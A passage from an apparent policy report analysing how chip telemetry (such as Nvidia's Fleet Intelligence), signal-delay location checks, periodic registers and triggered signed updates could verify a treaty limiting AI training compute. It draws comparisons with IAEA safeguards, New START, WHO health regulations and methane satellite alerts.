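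Nvidia's attestation service compares the evidence with reference values the company generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence adds the result to an inventory and groups the machines into "compute zones", which represent places such as a data center or a country. The operator's agent supplies the zone name. If it supplies none, the inventory lists the machine as "Unassigned".

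Figures that combine cryptographic checks with operator-supplied data can look more reliable than they are. Suppose the inventory shows 50,000 GPUs in one zone, and each has passed an authenticity check. Cryptography supports the claim that the chips are genuine, but their location in that data center may rest on a label that an employee typed during installation. A verification body that received only the total could not tell which parts the operator had supplied.

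Software updates can also introduce errors. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.9 list new names for several data fields, including "location" in place of "geoLocation". Nvidia kept the old names available for now, but a recipient that did not update its own programs might eventually stop getting location data.

The commercial system differs most from a treaty feed at the last stage, receipt, because the customer gets the data. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for US audits. The operator can download its inventory as a CSV file, which is plain text that anyone can edit, so a verification body would want to collect the data itself. Nvidia offers a program that retrieves inventory reports with an access key,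 and an operator could in principle give an inspector a key. The verification body would also need to keep its own copies, because records needed to settle a dispute about events two years earlier might already be gone. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change the period.

The agent can also send telemetry in a common open format to recipients other than Nvidia, so a treaty organization could run its own receiving server. The organization would still need Nvidia's reference values to check the signed evidence, so the governments concerned would be relying on an American company as an intermediary.

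### Estimating location from signal delay

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The software would measure the delay in communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to the version of the report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as precise as the location estimates of other internet services.

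The method relies on a physical limit. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A signal that goes to a chip and back within one millisecond can have covered at most 200 km in total, so the chip is no more than 100 km away:

maximum distance = (200 km per ms × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply after 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The area within that distance covers more than 3 million square kilometers and includes Jakarta and all of peninsular Malaysia, so the reply does not reveal which country or building the chip is in. But it rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 ms through fiber.

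Timing a chip's signed reply gives only an upper limit on its distance. Cables rarely follow the shortest route, and network equipment adds delay. If the chip took 5 ms to produce its signature, the estimate would grow by 500 km. An operator can also make the chip seem farther away by deliberately slowing the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key or the signal can take a faster path than the estimate assumes. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is almost no evidence of where it is.

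Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light through fiber, so a reply could take a faster path than fiber. A cautious verification body would therefore assume that the chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time, so a 10 ms reply would place it within 1,500 km.

Timing a chip's replies to several servers can narrow down its location. Singapore and Jakarta are about 890 km apart. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 ms and one in Jakarta within 6 ms, it must be within 500 km of Singapore and 600 km of Jakarta, an area roughly 200 km wide and 650 km long. To do this worldwide, the verification body would need trusted servers near every declared data center. Even then, delay could hardly distinguish neighboring cities such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, where moving a chip a few kilometers can put it across the boundary.

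Delay measurements could test a declared address, but the address itself would still have to come from the operator or an inspector. If a state declares a data center near Singapore and its chips regularly answer a Singapore server within 2 ms, that supports the declaration. Nvidia may not have even a rough location estimate for every chip in the service, since Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from all customers who use the software.

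### Comparing the feed with the register

The table compares each item in the draft treaty's register with what such a feed could deliver. It also includes undeclared sites, as well as owners, purposes and planned sites, which another agreement might cover.

| Register item | What a feed can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The operator's label and a maximum distance from a server | The address and the building |
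| Type | The model, for chips the feed supports | Older chips and other makers' chips |
| Quantity | The number of chips now reporting | Chips in storage, under repair or switched off |
| Serial number | The chip's identity, which newer chips can authenticate | Chips that have never connected |
| Interconnection | Link hardware and traffic at each server | The full wiring between servers |
| Owner | The account that enrolled the machine | The legal owner and any customer renting it |
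| Purpose | Utilization, power draw and network traffic | What the computation is for |
| Planned sites | Nothing | Everything |
| Undeclared sites | Nothing directly | Everything, unless sales records provide a lead |

Type and serial number are the easiest items to automate. The maker knows which key it put into which chip, so it could match a signed message to a serial number without asking the operator. This would remove many of the typing errors in a register of 500,000 chips. But Fleet Intelligence supports only Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It does not cover Nvidia's older A100, which smugglers have also moved through Southeast Asia, or accelerators from Google, AMD or China's Huawei. A treaty feed would need an equivalent system for each maker, and the makers would have to agree on what the readings mean.

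Quantity is hard to report through a feed because the draft's register includes broken and surplus chips, while a feed counts only chips that have power and a connection. If a site has 50,000 accelerators and 2 percent of them are in repair or in boxes, the feed would show 49,000 even if everyone were honest. The missing 1,000 chips are more than 60 times the number the draft allows a single cluster to have outside the register.

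To apply the draft's definition of a cluster, the recipient would need to know how the host machines are linked. An agent can report the network hardware in its own server and the traffic through it. The recipient would have to work out the connections between servers from thousands of these reports or from the switches themselves. Even a complete map of the current network would not show whether technicians could join two separate groups of servers with a few new cables.

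A feed is a poor guide to ownership. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to GPU owners, operators and tenants, so the account holder may not own the GPUs. If an owner and a tenant both enrolled the same machine, the recipient would have to compare chip identities to avoid counting it twice. Company records and contracts are better evidence of ownership than any sensor data.

Telemetry gives only hints about what chips are being used for. Thousands of chips that run near full power for weeks and exchange data constantly are probably training a model, while a load that rises and falls with the working day suggests a service for users. An operator who knew what the recipient was looking for could run other work alongside the training to blur the pattern. Identifying the user is a separate problem, because a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any components, as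 TecnoAndroid notes.

The feed cannot report plans for new buildings, because a building that does not exist yet has no chips to send data. The draft also requires states to announce chip transfers in advance, which depends on someone disclosing an intention.

A feed does not cover undeclared sites unless somebody enrolls their machines. Under the process in Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, the customer applies and waits for approval, so a company that wanted to hide a cluster would not apply. The service could still help indirectly if enrollment were nearly universal. Nvidia could compare the chips it had sold with those that had reported at least once, and inspectors could ask the buyers about the rest. But with perhaps 2 percent of the world's capacity connected, almost all the chips that had never reported would be ones nobody has hidden.

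### When genuine messages mislead

A recent smuggling case shows how authentic data could mislead. Bloomberg found servers with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, and their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* does not mention whether anyone had enrolled the servers in Fleet Intelligence.

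Suppose someone registered GPU servers under a zone named after Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and then moved them to Shanghai. An operator there could reconnect the servers and keep the label. Each day the GPUs would sign fresh evidence, their firmware would match the reference values, and the service would record a pass. The signatures would be valid, but the inventory would still list the chips in Malaysia.

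A delay test would give the recipient reason for suspicion. Servers in Johor should answer a machine in Singapore within a few milliseconds, but these servers would take at least 38. The operator could blame a badly routed connection, and the measurement alone could not refute that. Someone would have to visit Johor and look for the servers. Nvidia seems to accept this limit, since it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery even where it requires the software.

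The same problem affects reporting on how chips are used. Attestation can show that a GPU runs approved firmware, but approved firmware will also run prohibited training jobs. An operator might also split a large job among several sites so that each site's readings look ordinary. To detect such jobs, the verification body would need evidence about the computation itself, such as the reruns the draft proposes.

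### When a chip stops reporting

A missing message is even harder to interpret. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* advises operators whose machines do not connect to check that the agent is running, that the server can find its GPUs and driver, and that no firewall blocks the traffic. A problem with any of these can make a working machine disappear from the feed. A technician may also have switched the machine off for repairs, or someone may have taken it away.

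The pattern of missing messages gives some evidence of why chips stopped reporting. If a server's agent still reports seven GPUs where there used to be eight, the network is working, so the eighth chip has probably failed or someone has removed it. If a whole building stops reporting at once, the most likely cause is a power cut or a network failure. But a state could remove chips during a planned outage, when everyone expects the messages to stop.

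A separate power meter would help more. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 4,000 of them at full load use about 2.8 megawatts before cooling. If 4,000 chips stop reporting and the building's consumption does not fall, they are probably still running, disconnected from the feed. If consumption drops by about 3 megawatts, the chips are no longer running there, but a meter cannot show whether they were switched off or removed from the building. A camera at the loading dock or an inspector with a list of serial numbers could.

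When the chips reconnect and sign a new reply, the recipient learns that they still exist and may get a rough idea of where they are. The reply does not show what they did while disconnected, because a training run does not need a connection to the monitoring service. At the rate the draft assumes for H100s, 4,000 of them would reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

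## How quickly a periodic declaration goes out of date

The draft treaty lets a state go 90 days between registers. Most chips stay where they are from one quarter to the next, so a 90-day-old register can still be largely right. But 4,000 disconnected chips could finish a prohibited training run in about three days. How much the delay matters depends on how fast a country adds chips and how fast someone could misuse them.

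### The age of a declaration

A register describes a state's chips on the day officials counted them. Let L be the time between that count and the register's arrival at the verification body, and T the time between one register and the next. The information is L old when it arrives and T + L old just before the next register replaces it, so on average:

average age = L + T/2

The draft sets T, the time between declarations, at 90 days or less. It requires each register to be accurate but does not fix the date of the count. If a treaty set T at 90 days and gave officials 30 days to collect the operators' figures, much as nuclear safeguards do for inventory changes, the information would be between 30 and 120 days old, and 75 days old on average. Filing twice as often would lower the average to about 52 days but double the paperwork. If operators instead reported to the national authority through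 software, and the collection time L fell to five days, the average would be 50 days with no extra registers. Automation can therefore make a signed declaration more current without replacing it.

An old list is a problem only if the stock of chips has changed. Suppose the stock doubles every D months. After t months, the chips that officials counted make up 2^(−t/D) of the new total, and the rest arrived after the count:

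share acquired since the count = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

If the doubling time D is ten months, about 19 percent of the stock is missing from a three-month-old register. Ten months is an assumed figure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which is a doubling every 8.7 months. The comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and includes all chips sold up to each date, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

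| Growth of the stock | Missing after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 months (assumed) | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 2.6 times a year (latest measurement) | 21% | 38% | 62% |
| 3.3 times a year (Epoch AI's earlier average since 2022) | 26% | 45% | 70% |

Epoch AI also tracks the computing power that companies add each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at this rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because older chips will become a tiny part of it, and the three-month figure will settle at about 20 percent. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

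These estimates come from sales figures, and most of the uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An error of the same proportion in both years would not affect the growth rate, so the 21 percent is probably more reliable than any estimate of the total. The data count chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which may not be installed yet.

The percentages refer to computing capacity, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of the Google accelerators that Broadcom supplies rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing capacity doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A register that listed only chip numbers would understate this growth, which is a good reason for the draft to ask for chip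 types as well.

Individual countries add computing capacity less smoothly than the formula assumes. Colossus 1, a data center built by Elon Musk's AI company, grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. A country with one such site could double its stock in under six months, while a country that added nothing could file the same list all year and still be accurate. This is why arms control treaties such as New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, supplement periodic lists with notices of individual changes.

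The treaty could also slow the growth. Article VI of the draft allows limits on chip production that would let countries replace aging chips but expand only modestly. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year, a three-month-old register would miss 2.4 percent of it. Growth is therefore a weaker argument for fast reporting under the draft than under a milder agreement that lets the industry expand.

### How long a prohibited run takes

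Misuse could make a register useless even if no country bought another chip. The estimate of 7.3 days for 16 H100s to reach 10^22 FLOP assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. That is 117 days of work for a single chip. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as much work:

days to reach 10^24 FLOP = 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A ban could stop people from substantially improving these models, though it could not recall them.

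| H100s | Time to 10^23 FLOP (further training of an older model) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (new model) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

Real runs would take longer, especially in the bottom rows. Large groups of chips lose time to failures and to waiting for one another, and the developer must prepare the data and test the code beforehand. But a state could do most of that preparation on a small, legal group of chips, so other parties to a treaty could not count on the preparation time as warning.

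A training run can also exceed the legal limit without producing anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly to leave room for better algorithms, and they concede that nobody knows where that level is. If it were 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach it, and at least one register would fall due during the run. A treaty meant to catch every breach therefore needs much faster reporting than one meant only to prevent the worst outcome. However, if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a hundredfold margin between the limit and the dangerous level would disappear in a little over four years.

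### What each arrangement would catch

A prohibited run on 1,000 chips takes 12 days. If it starts on a random day, the chance that a register falls due before it ends is 12 in 90, or about 13 percent. With 10,000 chips the chance is about 1 percent. A government could reduce the chance to zero by starting the run the day after filing, provided it used more than about 130 H100s, which is enough to finish within 90 days.

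The table compares the register with the draft's 14-day notice of chip transfers and with a feed that reports daily, as often as Nvidia's service checks that each chip is genuine.

| Event | 90-day register | 14-day notice | Daily feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company openly installs 1,000 new chips | Lists them up to 90 days later, plus processing time | Announces them two weeks before they move | Counts them once they connect |
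| An operator uses 10,000 declared chips for a prohibited run | No sign | No sign | One or two readings of unusually busy chips |
| A state secretly moves 1,000 chips out of a declared site | A gap, if inspectors compare the next register with the site | No notice arrives | The chips fall silent within a day |
| A state trains a model on 1,000 chips that it never declared | No sign | No sign | No sign |

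For honest states, the notice is the fastest of these arrangements, because it arrives before the chips move, while the verification body can still refuse the transfer. A state that meant to cheat would not send a notice, but if every lawful shipment has one, a customs officer or an informant who sees servers leaving without a notice has found a breach, even without knowing where the servers are going.

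In the second row, the register would stay correct throughout the violation because it does not cover how chips are used. A daily feed would show that 10,000 chips were busy, but if they were usually busy with permitted work, the readings might look ordinary. More frequent readings would give more chances to notice a change. With hourly readings, even 100,000 chips could not finish the prohibited work between one reading and the next, but there would be little time to interpret the readings.

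The feed has its clearest advantage in the third row. If 1,000 chips stopped reporting, the recipient would know by the next day, at least 11 days before those chips could finish a prohibited run. With the register alone, the recipient might not discover the gap until long after the run was over.

### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has dealt with a similar question for decades. It starts from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. This takes days for plutonium that is already metal. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months because the state must first separate it chemically, and low-enriched uranium may take up to a year because it needs further enrichment. The agency usually aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched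 uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

According to IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should assume that a cheating state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The time to detection should then roughly match the conversion time, though it may be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In practice the match is loose, since a detection time of one month is much longer than a state would need to shape plutonium metal.

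For chips, the equivalent of conversion time is the time needed to move them, connect them and complete the run. If a treaty copied the IAEA's assumptions, verifiers would assume that a state had already prepared a hidden building with power and cooling, collected its data and tested its training code. Moving the chips might then take only a few days, and a cautious verification body would ignore that delay.

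The agency sets a bomb's worth of plutonium at 8 kilograms, but there is no equivalent number of chips, because any number can reach the limit eventually. The deadline therefore has to depend on how many chips are missing. A 90-day deadline is short enough for groups of up to about 130 H100s, a two-week deadline for up to about 835, and a one-day deadline for up to about 11,700. The draft's quarterly register therefore suits the smallest clusters it covers but is far too slow for a large data center. A treaty could call for daily data from large sites and quarterly lists from small ones, which would spare small operators the cost of a feed.

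A site with 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about three hours, so no deadline would be short enough. The verification body would have to lengthen the conversion time at such a site. Article VII of the draft would let it restrict how many operations chips perform per second or how much data they exchange. If a restriction held 10,000 H100s to a tenth of the assumed speed, a prohibited run would take about 12 days instead of 28 hours. The restriction would also slow lawful work, and it would have to withstand tampering by the site's owner.

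Fast detection also does little against slow diversion. FDD (2017), an American think tank, describes two parts of the IAEA's inspection goal. The timeliness part concerns abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once. The quantity part concerns whether a bomb's worth of material has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year, and the agency gives it more weight in practice. FDD also notes that missing either part is not in itself evidence of diversion.

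An operator could also divert chips slowly, by reporting 20 accelerators a week as broken and moving them elsewhere. After a year it would have more than 1,000. At a site with 50,000 chips, each week's loss would look like ordinary wear, whether the data arrived hourly or monthly. The better defense is a careful yearly count, in which inspectors match serial numbers against the register and ask to see the broken chips. The draft's rule that broken chips stay on the register would make such a count possible.

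Money spent on faster reporting therefore can't be spent on more accurate counting. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found that opinions differed widely on how the IAEA should divide its effort between the two. Many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody had diverted material than about deterring cheats through the risk of early detection. Parties to a chip agreement could disagree in the same way. Governments that mainly wanted reassurance about one another could accept slower reports than governments that expected someone to race for a dangerous model.

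### When speed does not help

A feed gives up-to-date figures only for the chips connected to it. At the latest growth rate, a register that was complete and honest when filed misses 21 percent of the stock three months later. A feed covering less than 79 percent of the stock would always miss more than that. Nvidia's service covers perhaps 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so for now even an old register would give a much fuller count, if states were willing to file one.

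The missing chips also probably include the ones that matter most. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Assuming $50,000 for each accelerator and its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 60,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could finish a prohibited run in about five hours. Epoch AI published this analysis in September 2026, more than eight months after the end of the period it covers. A faster feed would not have shortened that delay, because no smuggler would have enrolled the servers in it.

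Even a prompt warning helps only if someone reads it. The world's data centers hold about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. One message a day from each chip would be far more than any staff could read, so software would have to choose which messages they should check, and every false alarm would waste their time.

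The response takes time as well. Suppose 1,000 chips stop reporting and the recipient notices within a day. Analysts spend two days ruling out a network fault. The draft's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, takes another day to approve a challenge inspection, and the state then has 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors would arrive after five days, a week before the chips could finish a prohibited run. With 2,400 or more chips, the run could already be over. If the suspect were the United States or China, approval might take much longer.

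The inspectors would also find empty racks, because the chips would be running somewhere else. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips. To stop the run, the other parties would have to find the building in the remaining week or persuade the government to reveal it. After that, the developer could copy the finished model to other computers within hours, and recovering the chips would not undo the violation.

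## Feeds that trigger a signed update

An agreement could use changes in the feed to trigger signed updates. A feed can show within a day that 1,000 chips have stopped reporting, but only someone authorized to speak for the state can say officially where they went. The state would still file its register every 90 days, and it would also have to sign an update for the affected site within a few days of a large enough change in the feed.

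### The procedure

1. The state signs a baseline, a register with the number, types and serial numbers of the accelerators at each site.
2. The feed counts the accelerators that report from each site, and the verification body's software compares the count with the baseline every day.
3. If the difference is larger than the agreement allows, it sets off a trigger. For example, the rule could be a gap of more than 5 percent of the declared number.
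4. The verification body sends the national authority a notice with the site, the two figures and the serial numbers that have gone silent. This starts the deadline.
5. Before the deadline, an authorized official signs one of four answers: confirm, correct, explain or dispute.
6. If no answer arrives, a consequence written into the agreement follows automatically.
7. Every 90 days, the state signs the whole register again, whether or not it has received any notices.

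The four answers commit the state to different facts:

| Answer | What the government signs | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The site has changed. The state gives the new count and says where the chips went or came from. | The chips at their new address |
| Correct | The site has not changed, but the register contained an error. The state replaces the entry. | Delivery and installation records |
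| Explain | The register is right, and the missing chips are on site but not reporting. The state gives the reason and a date for their return. | The idle chips |
| Dispute | The register is right and the feed is wrong. | The sensors, and a count on site |

The first three answers settle the matter unless inspectors find otherwise, while a disputed reading needs a procedure of its own.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American security policy publication, describes a related arrangement for a US-Chinese agreement on large training runs. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. A trigger would add a step before the request for access, requiring the state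 to commit to an account of what happened.

The 90-day signature covers what the trigger misses. With a 5 percent trigger, up to 1,000 chips can stop reporting at a site of 20,000 without any notice, and 50 such sites could lose 50,000 in total. The state has to account for those chips when it signs the next register. The trigger also works only at data centers that the verification body knows about, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden ones as a separate task. American power plants already use a similar system, combining a feed of hourly emissions data with a periodic signed certificate.

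### A site that falls from 20,000 to 18,600

Suppose a state has declared 20,000 H100s at one site. The feed takes a reading at 6 a.m. each day, the trigger is 5 percent, and the state has 72 hours to answer a notice.

| Day | Reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 19,640 | The gap is 1.8 percent because 360 chips are under repair. Nobody sends a notice. |
| Monday | 18,600 | The gap is 7 percent. Analysts check that other sites are reporting normally and send a notice at noon. The national authority acknowledges it and calls the operator. |
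| Tuesday | 18,600 | The operator reports that a cooling pump failed on Sunday night and that staff shut down 130 servers with eight chips each. |
| Wednesday | 18,600 | An official visits the site and compares the serial numbers on the 1,040 idle chips and the 360 under repair with those in the notice. |
| Thursday | 18,600 | Before noon, the government signs the answer "explain" and gives the following Monday as the date for the pump's repair. |
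| Following Monday | 19,640 | The chips report again, and the verification body closes the notice. |

The register correctly shows 20,000 throughout. The government has added a signed statement that 1,400 particular chips were in the building on Wednesday. If inspectors later find one of them in another country, the state can't blame a sensor. Wednesday's visit is therefore the most important step, because without it the government would be signing whatever the operator told it.

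If the operator had instead moved the 130 servers to another data center, the right answer would be "confirm". The state would sign for 18,960 chips at the first site and 1,040 at the second. It would also be admitting that it had not given the 14 days' notice that the draft requires before a transfer.

Suppose the state does not answer by the deadline at noon on Thursday. If the draft's Executive Council takes a day to approve a challenge inspection and the state uses its full 24 hours to open the site, inspectors enter at noon on Saturday. By then, chips that left just after Sunday's reading would have been gone for six and a quarter days. All 1,400 chips together would need about 8.4 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have a little over two days to find them. If a missed deadline triggered an inspection automatically, without a council vote, they would have three days.

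### Choosing the trigger

A 5 percent trigger looks generous if chips fail one at a time. Suppose each of the 20,000 accelerators has a 2 percent chance of being out of service on any day, independently of the others. On average 400 would be silent, with a standard deviation of

√(20,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 20

Chance alone would almost never take the number above 480, so it would cause hardly any false alarms even with a 3 percent trigger. But pumps, network switches and power lines each serve many servers, and their failures would set off most of the notices. If an agreement covered 2,000 sites, and each had three such failures a year, the verification body would send 6,000 notices a year, or about 16 a day. It could send fewer by waiting a day for a second reading, since staff repair many faults within hours, but this would also give a cheating state an extra day.

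A percentage trigger also lets the largest sites lose the most chips without a signed update. With a 5 percent trigger, a site with 100,000 H100s could lose up to 5,000, and that many chips could reach the draft's limit in 2.3 days, before a 72-hour deadline passed. The agreement could set the trigger at 5 percent or 1,000 chips, whichever is smaller. The largest sites would always have more than 1,000 chips under ordinary repair, so operators would have to list those chips by serial number, and the software would leave them out of the gap.

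A rise in the count should also trigger a notice, because the new chips may come from an undeclared site. A single serial number that appears in no state's register should be enough to trigger one, since it shows that a list somewhere is incomplete. The software should measure the gap against inspectors' last on-site count. If it used the most recent signed register instead, a state could lower its number by 4 percent every quarter and never receive a notice.

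No formula can settle how much uncertainty governments should accept. In early 1963, according to the War on the Rocks article, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Governments could similarly fail to agree on whether to set a trigger at 3 percent or 5 percent.

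### New START's data and notices

New START, which took effect in February 2011, provides the longest recent experience with periodic data and event notices. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged a database listing the numbers, types and bases of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with figures for March 1 and September 1. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, much like a chip's serial number.

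Between exchanges, a government had to send a notice when certain events occurred. It generally had five days to report a change in the database, such as a missile's move from a base to a repair facility. A government also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, sent and received the notices. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and its inspectors could compare what they saw with the latest data.

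By early 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, according to the US State Department. That is roughly six notifications a day. In the last full exchange, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

Each government knew when a notice was due without an automated feed, because its own armed forces had moved the missile and the treaty listed which movements counted. A government that left out a movement risked having its declarations contradicted by satellite photographs of the base or by the identifiers that inspectors read. An AI agreement could likewise list which planned changes require a notice, and use the feed to detect changes that nobody reported.

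The exchange ended for political reasons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its facilities, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would keep to the limits and continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, but it stopped supplying the treaty's data. The United States then withheld its half-yearly data too and, from June 1, notices about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

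For 12 years, therefore, each government could expect sending notices to be worthwhile, because it received the same kind in return. Once one side stopped, the other had little reason to continue. A chip agreement would have the same weakness, and punctual answers in calm years would be weak evidence of what happens in a crisis.

### Answers that the operator has already filed

Nuclear inspectors use the "mailbox" method to prevent an operator from tailoring its records to an inspection. A plant that makes reactor fuel receives uranium cylinders and ships finished fuel assemblies all year, and the IAEA cannot afford to keep inspectors there permanently. Instead, the operator records each arrival and shipment in a protected file before it knows whether an inspection is coming, and keeps each item on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days, open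 the file, and measure some of the items listed in it.

In the 1990s, the IAEA tested the method for six months at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina. Leslie Fishbone and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that plant staff made daily declarations in a computer mailbox while the agency carried out eight short-notice inspections. They concluded that the approach was practical for a large plant. The IAEA has since used mailbox declarations at enrichment plants.

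A few visits can cover many entries. Suppose items stay on site for five days and inspectors come on eight random days in a period of 180. The chance that at least one visit falls within the five days after a particular false entry is

1 − (1 − 5/180)^8 ≈ 20 percent

An operator who made one false entry a month for six months would have about a 74 percent chance of being visited in at least one of those months. A visit alone might not expose the lie, since inspectors check only some items, but the operator could not withdraw the entry once they arrived.

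For chips, the mailbox would make the state's answers more credible. In the 20,000-chip example, the national authority knows from the notice that the feed shows 18,600, so a dishonest official could invent a fault that accounts for exactly 1,400 chips. If the operator had to file a daily count with a list of machines out of service, its entry for Monday morning would predate the notice. An entry that listed 130 servers with a failed cooling pump would support the state's explanation on Thursday, while one that listed those servers as working would contradict it. The mailbox would not stop an operator that planned ahead and filed a false entry on the day it moved the chips.

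### A request to verify an outside report

The international health system uses outside information much as the trigger would. The International Health Regulations (2005), which bind 196 states, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. Governments do not always do so, and WHO also collects reports from news media, laboratories and other sources. Under Article 10, it must ask the state concerned to verify such a report. The state has 24 hours to send an initial reply or acknowledge the request, and to share the public health information it has available.

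WHO cannot fine a state or enter it without consent. It must offer to help assess the danger, and if the state refuses, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough.

On December 31, 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1, 2020. According to WHO's chronology, they replied on January 3, reporting 44 cases of unknown cause. The reply on what became the Covid-19 pandemic was about a day late and did not establish how the disease spread.

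In 2019, Tanzania's government answered a disease report before it shared its evidence. WHO learned on September 10 of unofficial reports that someone in Dar es Salaam had died of suspected Ebola. Four days later the government officially reported that there was no Ebola in the country, but it did not send its samples to an outside laboratory for confirmation. On September 21, WHO announced that it had still not received the clinical details or test results despite several requests. Britain and the United States then warned travelers about the reports.

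Two cases are too few to show how often states meet the 24-hour deadline, but they do show that a government can satisfy a request for a reply by saying very little. An acknowledgement is easy to give, and a bare "no Ebola" is hard for outsiders to refute. A chip agreement should therefore specify what an answer must contain. A state that chose "explain" would have to list the silent chips by serial number and give their location in the building, so that an inspector could check.

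Reporting this detail carries a risk. As the War on the Rocks article points out, patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better tools. The form could offer a short list of reasons, such as cooling, power or network failure, and leave out engineering details such as the pump model, which inspectors would need far less than the serial numbers.

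### Satellite alerts that most governments ignore

The closest existing parallel to an automated trigger is the Methane Alert and Response System of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which uses satellites to detect large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from oil and gas sites. Software scans the satellite images. At least two specialists then check each possible leak, and analysts identify the facility and its likely operator, according to the International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. The government receives an email with the leak's coordinates, time and estimated size, along with the satellite images, usually one to seven days after detection.

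The alert imposes no duty. UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions* says that whether and when to act "rests entirely with the relevant government and/or operator". After 30 days, UNEP publishes the detection and whether anyone responded. It counts an alert as answered when the government's contact person sends information about the leak, even if nobody has repaired it.

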